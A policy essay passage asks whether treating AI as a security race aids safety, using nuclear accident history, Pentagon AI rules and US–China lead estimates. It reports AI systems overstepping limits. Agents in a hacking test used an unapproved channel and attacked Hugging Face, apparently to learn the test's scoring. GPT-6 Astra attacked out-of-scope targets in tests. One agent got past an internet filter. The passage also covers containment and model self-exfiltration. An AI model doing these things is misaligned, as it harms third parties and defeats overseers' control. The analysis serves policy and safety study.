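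Thorbecke called the military agreement the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks contained one sentence on AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. Neither government appears to have said whether the incident channel is working. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in December.

An incident channel is a poor test of whether race framing blocks cooperation, because neither side gives up any of its lead by opening one. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. Sharing ways to test models would be a better test, since a method that exposes a model's dangers may also reveal what the model can do. Bessent expected such an exchange, which suggests that some American officials think it is compatible with trying to win. Neither government appears to have announced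 one since.

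## How security establishments handle accidents and control failures

Defenders of framing AI as a national security race expect security agencies to treat a loss of control over AI as a threat, and to make careless AI laboratories more disciplined. Governments have managed nuclear and biological weapons for decades while competing with dangerous rivals, so their record with those weapons is a reasonable test of both expectations.

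### A danger that physicists could calculate

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb met in Berkeley. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen. If the reaction spread, it could burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the idea so seriously that he crossed the country by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton.

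Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Let G(T) be the energy that fusion releases each second at temperature T, and L(T) the energy lost each second, mostly as radiation. The fire dies out if

L(T) > G(T)

at every temperature the bomb can produce. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the losses were larger. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same result in a fuller report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), but still wanted more work on the question because their argument was complicated and few experiments supported it.

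This is good evidence for the defenders. The Americans thought they were racing Nazi Germany, and they still stopped to check. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, which is the opposite of "Better dead than Red". But he wrote this after the war, and the check was quick and reassuring. Nobody knows what the project would have done if the physicists had found a one-in-twenty chance of disaster.

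Weapons scientists also made serious mistakes. In 1954 they expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. AI developers are in a worse position than either group of physicists because they have no equation for predicting when a system will stay under control.

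### Always and never

American officials wanted nuclear weapons that would always explode when the president ordered it and never explode otherwise. These aims conflict, because any switch or lock that prevents an accident could also fail in a war and stop the weapon from exploding. A military AI system that its operators can shut down has the same problem, since an enemy might find a way to shut it down too.

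In 1968 the United States adopted a strict safety standard for new weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a crash or fire. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been

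1 − (1 − 0.000001)^32,

or about one in 31,000.

Most of those accidents happened before 1968, to weapons built to lower standards. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One deployed its parachute and went through most of its arming steps. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it.

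In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with one American soldier guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. American commanders were slower to accept locks on weapons that only their own forces handled. Missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s, because the Navy feared that a crew might be unable to fire when it had to.

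Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. Even if Blair was wrong, the armed forces were quicker to keep weapons from other people than to restrain themselves. If they treat AI the same way, they'll protect model weights from China long before they accept limits on what their own systems can do.

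### Safeguards that cause accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear record to compare two theories of accidents. According to the first, an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, train people well, learn from mistakes and add backups. According to the second, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to react. On this view, backups add complexity, and people who fear blame hide their mistakes. Sagan had expected the nuclear record to fit the first, more optimistic theory, but found that it fitted the second better.

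During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring meant the alarm set off the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

A backup can create a new danger, as a 1968 crash showed. The United States kept a bomber flying near its radar base at Thule, Greenland, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. That year, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, American commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would have in a real attack. A laboratory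 that uses one AI system to monitor another could have a similar problem, since both might fail for the same reason.

The defenders can point out that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and that the United States stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert after the Thule crash. But the armed forces learned only after crashes had scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland, and a control failure in a very powerful AI might leave no chance to learn. Rendall and colleagues also argue that because nuclear war has not happened, states behave as if deterrence will work forever, and that governments may become just as complacent once AI seems well aligned.

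### Fear of attack and a hidden accident

In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so they built a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. Once officials had switched it on in a crisis, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether the leadership could still communicate. If it detected explosions and the leadership's communications had failed, officers in a protected bunker could fire rockets that would send launch orders to the remaining missiles.

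Rendall and colleagues treat the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but built one that left the last decision to the officers in the bunker. The Soviet establishment therefore saw the danger of removing people entirely, but fear of a first strike still led it to reduce their role. A government that believed a rival's AI could disarm it would have the same fear.

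In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed medical records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

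The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so its officials could not admit the leak at Sverdlovsk without revealing that they were breaking the treaty. This secrecy made the accident worse, because local doctors had to treat patients without knowing that the patients had inhaled a biological weapon. Scientists elsewhere could learn nothing from the leak for more than a decade. Sverdlovsk was a high-containment laboratory run by a security establishment, and defenders of the national security framing offer high-containment laboratories as a model for handling dangerous AI.

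### Rules for military AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has never been clearly defined, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would partly address this by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, shut it down and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help with the failure to learn from mistakes that Sagan found in organisations.

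The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. In June President Trump also ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

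The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the military follows its guidelines on responsible AI and surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. These figures come from KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

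The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to follow the guidelines. Staffing is a clearer sign of priorities. The division that teaches the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had hired only three by February 2026, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the remaining posts. KJZZ notes that Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI.

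The Pentagon is stricter about software. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September, programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change an AI makes to functions that matter for safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* also describes rules against entering non-public military information into unapproved AI tools. Most of this is ordinary protection against bugs and leaks, but human review would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to plant harmful code. The Pentagon accepted this limit even though the same guidance promotes AI as a way to deliver software faster, so its officials don't always treat safety as an obstacle.

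### Human control over nuclear launch

The three largest nuclear powers have all promised some human control over nuclear weapons. The United States and China did so in the Biden–Xi pledge of 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* also quotes a 2026 Russian report as stating that human judgement plays "a decisive role", and a November 2025 Chinese white paper that gives people ultimate responsibility. According to the encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control*, an American defence official said in February 2026 that keeping a human in the loop remained Pentagon policy.

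New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden–Xi pledge "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were unlikely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. Promises not to do something leaders already had little interest in doing are weak evidence that governments would accept limits on AI that they wanted to use. The promises also have no common meaning. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding among states of terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop".

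A person who makes the final decision may depend on a machine for all their information. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and reported the warning as a false alarm. He had reason to doubt the system because it was new and showed only a handful of missiles. An officer whose AI had been right for years might not have doubted it. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". The Senate committee's draft has this weakness because it would ban AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing the targets.

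### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded in March 2026 by formally declaring the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that this label has usually applied to foreign adversaries.

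Two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. In August a California judge rejected a designation under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", holding that a company openly enforcing its contract did not qualify. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

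The judges in the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but in their view the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing national security tasks. In the terms used for nuclear weapons, the Pentagon's main concern was that the system always work when ordered.

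The case is only partly about control failure. The ban on surveillance concerns civil liberties, and Anthropic's contract left operational decisions to the military. But Amodei also makes a safety argument, that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon treated the resulting limit as a threat to its operations. The Pentagon's concern is also reasonable, because an army needs to know what its equipment will do, and a private supplier that can change this has unelected power over the army. A government could address both concerns by setting the limit in law.

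It is unclear whether race framing had much to do with the dispute. The break came on the eve of the American war with Iran, when commanders had more immediate reasons than China to want unrestricted tools. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

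### Government bodies that look for control failures

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the best current evidence for the defenders. In September 2026 it reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In a simulated network, the model attacked targets outside its permitted scope by corrupting software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

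The public version has its filters on, so the tests do not show how often it would do this. Still, a security body looked for a system that exceeds its orders and told the public what it found. But the institute published the result more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, and it has no power to block a release. Britain also set it up without claiming that one country would win a race to superintelligence, so the institute is better evidence for treating AI as a security matter than for framing it as a race.

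The American government's newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, has a different emphasis. Trump created it on 4 October 2026 to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and said it would also protect Americans' interests, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director. Mint's profiles of the four describe careers in law, business and investment, and none in AI research.

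The force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that it will examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing law. This could become a check on control failures. But when Clayton described the stakes, he said, "The risk of not being first is high". That remark is weaker evidence than his report will be, but an intelligence chief who sees second place as the main risk may treat news of an escaped AI as a reason to fix the problem quickly, and is less likely to treat it as a reason to stop.

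### Keeping thieves out and keeping AI in

A laboratory has to stop outsiders from stealing its model weights, and it also has to stop its own AI systems from doing things nobody approved. Security agencies have far more experience with theft. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five levels of protection according to the attackers that each should stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
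- Level 2 stops professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3 stops criminal groups and dishonest employees.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 stops those agencies even when the theft is a top priority.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at level two or three. That May, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. No leading laboratory appears to have claimed since then that it could stop a determined effort by Chinese intelligence.

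Some security measures would stop both a thief and an escaping AI. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its servers. If a model's weights took up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the limit were one million bits a second, a spy or the model itself would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy them out. The real limits are not public, and compressing the weights would shorten the time.

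But a laboratory could reach level 5 and still fail to contain its AI, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to isolate. The testing organisation METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. No one stole any weights. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

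Military practice might well have prevented this. Armed forces keep their most sensitive computers physically disconnected from the internet, and a hacking test run on such a network could not have reached Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that laboratories need more discipline, and some evidence that security agencies could provide it. The table compares the main measures those agencies might introduce.

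| Measure | Against theft | Against an AI that exceeds its orders | Effect on outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting data that leaves the servers | Strong | Strong against a system copying itself | None |
| Disconnecting dangerous tests from the internet | Strong | Strong | Little, if outside testers can visit |
| Restricting access to the weights | Strong | Useful if the limits also cover AI agents | Little |
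| Recording and reviewing activity | Useful | Useful | Helps if outsiders can see the records |
| Vetting staff | Useful | Almost none | Can exclude foreign researchers |
| Classifying methods and test results | Useful against spies | None | Very costly |

Most of these measures need no secrecy about what AI systems do. Rendall and colleagues note that racing encourages secrecy, so race framing matters most in the last row. The Pentagon already closes some discussions to the public. In November 2026 a federal judge called the work of Project Meridian, a panel advising Pete Hegseth on future military technology, "entirely opaque and closed to the public". IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that she ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records while three watchdog groups sue for access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI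 builds advanced models, helps lead the panel.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, and their findings were public within seven weeks. By contrast, Parker Jones's 1969 memo on Goldsboro did not become public until 2013. A government might have good reason to keep secret some details of an AI escape that could help hackers. It could still let independent scientists with security clearance read the full account and report to Congress on whether the repairs worked.

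## Whether a leader could keep its lead and spend it on safety

The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Dario Amodei that AI companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the internet. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He asked companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop training them. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

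Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that without China's agreement, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). His reasons, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), are that he expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are avoiding, and thinks a China that led in AI could dominate the democracies militarily.

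His plan therefore needs a lead long enough to be useful, even after theft and imitation. The leader then has to choose to use it for safety and get its rivals to adopt safety measures too.

### How long the lead is

Published estimates of the American lead range from two months to two years, largely because they measure different things. The lowest, two to three months, comes from an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that gives no source. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. That estimate compares open and closed models, not countries, although most leading Chinese companies publish their weights. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, but its estimate covered only hacking tasks.

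The newest estimates, from December 2026, cover a wider range of abilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to account for this, bringing its estimate to about nine.

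The highest estimates of the American lead are based on computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. These figures describe the lead the United States might have if China copied nothing, so they are a poor guide to the lead it could use for safety today.

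Even a nine-month lead is only a lead in general ability, which may not be the kind that matters. Bauschard points out that one country could have the better model for mathematics while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A government that could misjudge its lead by several months would have to keep some of it in reserve rather than spend it all on safety.

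### How much slowing a lead could pay for

Suppose the leader slows to a fraction r of its normal speed while its rival carries on as before. The leader then loses 1 − r months of its lead every month, so a lead of L months runs out after

L/(1 − r) months.

With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before China caught up. Either way, American AI would then be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. So unless there is an agreement, a country that doesn't want to fall behind can delay its AI only by the length of its lead. The table compares each estimate with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

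| Estimate | Lead in months | Short of one extra year by | Short of two extra years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | 2–3 | 9–10 | 21–22 |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| AI Security Institute, hacking only | 4–7 | 5–8 | 17–20 |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Epoch AI, as ChinaTalk cites it | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| ChinaTalk, with unreleased models | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| IFP, computing power only | 13 | 0 | 11 |
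| Astral Codex Ten, computing power only | 12–24 | 0 | 0–12 |

By every estimate based on the models themselves, the lead is too short to allow even one extra year of safety work. The leading American company would have even less time if its domestic competitors did not slow down too.

Slowing down could shrink America's lead less if China's progress partly depends on America's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. Chinese laboratories can train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that Americans have already tested, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones lose some of this help.

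Let c be the share of China's monthly progress that depends on new American advances. When the United States slows down, China slows by that share of the reduction, and the affordable delay grows from L to

L/(1 − c).

If c were one half, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. Nobody appears to have measured c. IFP estimates that copying closes about half of the gap that computing power alone would produce, but that estimate doesn't measure China's speed. Even after American progress slowed, Chinese laboratories would also keep benefiting from knowledge they already had.

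A government might instead limit how much computing power companies can use. IFP's figures imply that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Halving American laboratories' computing power would therefore delay their progress by about that long and leave them nearly four months of their lead. According to ChinaTalk, restrictions of this kind would use up part of the lead but not all of it.

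Another option is to wait longer before releasing finished models. If American laboratories waited an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy, and the actual gap between them might not shrink. The delay would help most against misuse by customers, and much less against a loss of control inside a laboratory, which could happen long before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

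Amodei has since proposed a more targeted delay, in which a company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A leader seven months ahead could accept delays of this length and still be ahead.

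But Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If he is right, no plausible American lead would be enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. The United States can therefore run safety tests without losing its lead, but the lead would be too short if alignment needs another decade.

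### Theft and imitation

China's main method of copying American models is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require stealing weights, so even a laboratory that kept out every foreign spy could still have its model copied through the service it sells to customers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude since September 2025, according to Chhabra's Senate testimony for the company that December. But Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

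In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

The reasoning a model produces before its answer is especially useful for distillation, and American companies have begun to hide it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

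Coding skill is harder to protect. A customer who uses Claude to write software can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and can check whether the result works. Chinese laboratories can learn from these steps without seeing any hidden reasoning. This matters for safety because coding is the easiest skill to copy, and a model would need it to help build its successor, since AI research is largely programming.

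China also relies on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, through legal sales, smuggling and, above all, rental in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and this kind of remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Department's November restrictions on remote access are too recent to show much effect.

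Race framing helps here if it persuades officials to close these routes. AEI, an American think tank, reports that a witness from the America First Policy Institute cited the threat from China when he called for an anti-distillation task force and security standards at AI laboratories. But people who invoke the race do not always protect the lead. David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", yet he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

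If the United States stopped all Chinese copying, its lead might grow from about seven months to the 13 or 14 estimated in ChinaTalk. China's speed would then no longer depend on America's, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month. If half of China's progress comes from American advances, as in the example above, a seven-month lead already allows 14 months of delay. Ending the copying might therefore add little to the total time the United States could delay without losing its lead. It would make the delay safer to plan, though, because nobody knows how much an American delay would slow China while copying continues.

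### Who has chosen to slow down

In 2026 the leading companies slowed down several times, usually after something had gone wrong. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

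On 31 August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in late September. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI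 set no end date for the pause and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence that a company is willing to slow down than a two-week delay, because OpenAI gave up a product it was nearly ready to sell. Still, a company whose agents have just attacked someone has legal and commercial reasons to stop. These pauses show that companies respond to accidents, but not that they would use a lead to prevent the first one.

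At the end of July, some of the companies' employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called on governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. The IFP researchers Fist and Khan and their colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but were unsure how dangerous it would be or whether pacing would do more good than harm. They recommended that the government prepare for pacing now so that it could act later.

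Companies, not the government, chose every pause described here. KPBS quotes President Trump calling the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development.

The American government did take one model offline. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreigners' access to it, and the model went offline the same day. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says the apparent trigger was a worry that users could get around its safeguards. The letter used export controls, which are designed to keep technology from rivals but can also cover foreign citizens inside the United States. The shutdown partly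 supports those who expect security officials to act on danger, but the letter restricted who could use a finished model and did not slow the development of the next one.

Since October, Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators inside the company, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. thezvi notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same promise, has given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

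Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and delayed one run of pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He puts the effect of the six-week delay at only two or three days, because other research continued. Both effects are very small compared with a seven-month lead. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic reasoned the same way on a smaller scale, about competitors rather than China, when it earlier dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

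### Getting a rival to follow

A leader that made only its own AI safe would still face whatever its rivals built. 80,000 Hours notes that China tends to match American capabilities about six months later, so a danger that American laboratories postponed would soon appear elsewhere. The leader could try to get its rivals to adopt its safety measures by persuading them, trading access to its technology, coercing them or negotiating a treaty.

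The gentlest way to use a lead is persuasion. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have to lead because leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. Persuasion works only if others trust the leader. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu fears for his own job and takes no pleasure in what he calls the "cruel arms race". He keeps working because he believes other companies would build the same systems without him, and because he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one researcher's view, but it suggests that an American lead can give people in China a reason to race. Persuasion also may not need a lead, since Chinese companies began to publish more safety tests in 2026, when the United States was only months ahead.

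A leader could offer China chips or models in return for inspections, and withdraw them if China broke the rules. Chinese companies want the chips, but their government, which would have to sign the deal, seems to care more about not depending on the United States. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards instead. Giving a rival access would also shrink the lead, since it could train on the chips and copy the models.

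Coercion depends on the leader's ability to seriously harm a rival that refuses, and it is the method most likely to make the rival act first. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window". As with other preventive attacks, the danger depends on how final China expects its defeat to be. A demand for safety inspections would be less frightening than a demand for obedience, but a government facing a much stronger rival could not be sure the demands would stop at inspections.

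A treaty would let the leader slow down for longer than its lead. If both countries slow down equally, a seven-month gap stays at seven months however long the slowdown lasts. This is why Lifland thinks very low risk probably requires international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would restart research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

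Fist and colleagues would extend the lead first, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, and would also fund technology that lets rivals check each other's compliance. They disagree with Lifland about what would get China to negotiate. Beijing's dismissal of Amodei's essay as a Cold War plan slightly favours Lifland, though China might have rejected any American proposal. With Lifland's approach, the United States would at least know how much of its lead it was risking. If it paused for three months and China did not respond, a seven-month lead would shrink to about four months.

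### "Get ahead first"

Race framing can help a country build a lead but then make it politically hard to spend that lead on safety. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls on China would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei gives no figure either, and writes that the lead should be as large as possible. Without a defined target, every gain can become a reason to pursue the next one. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

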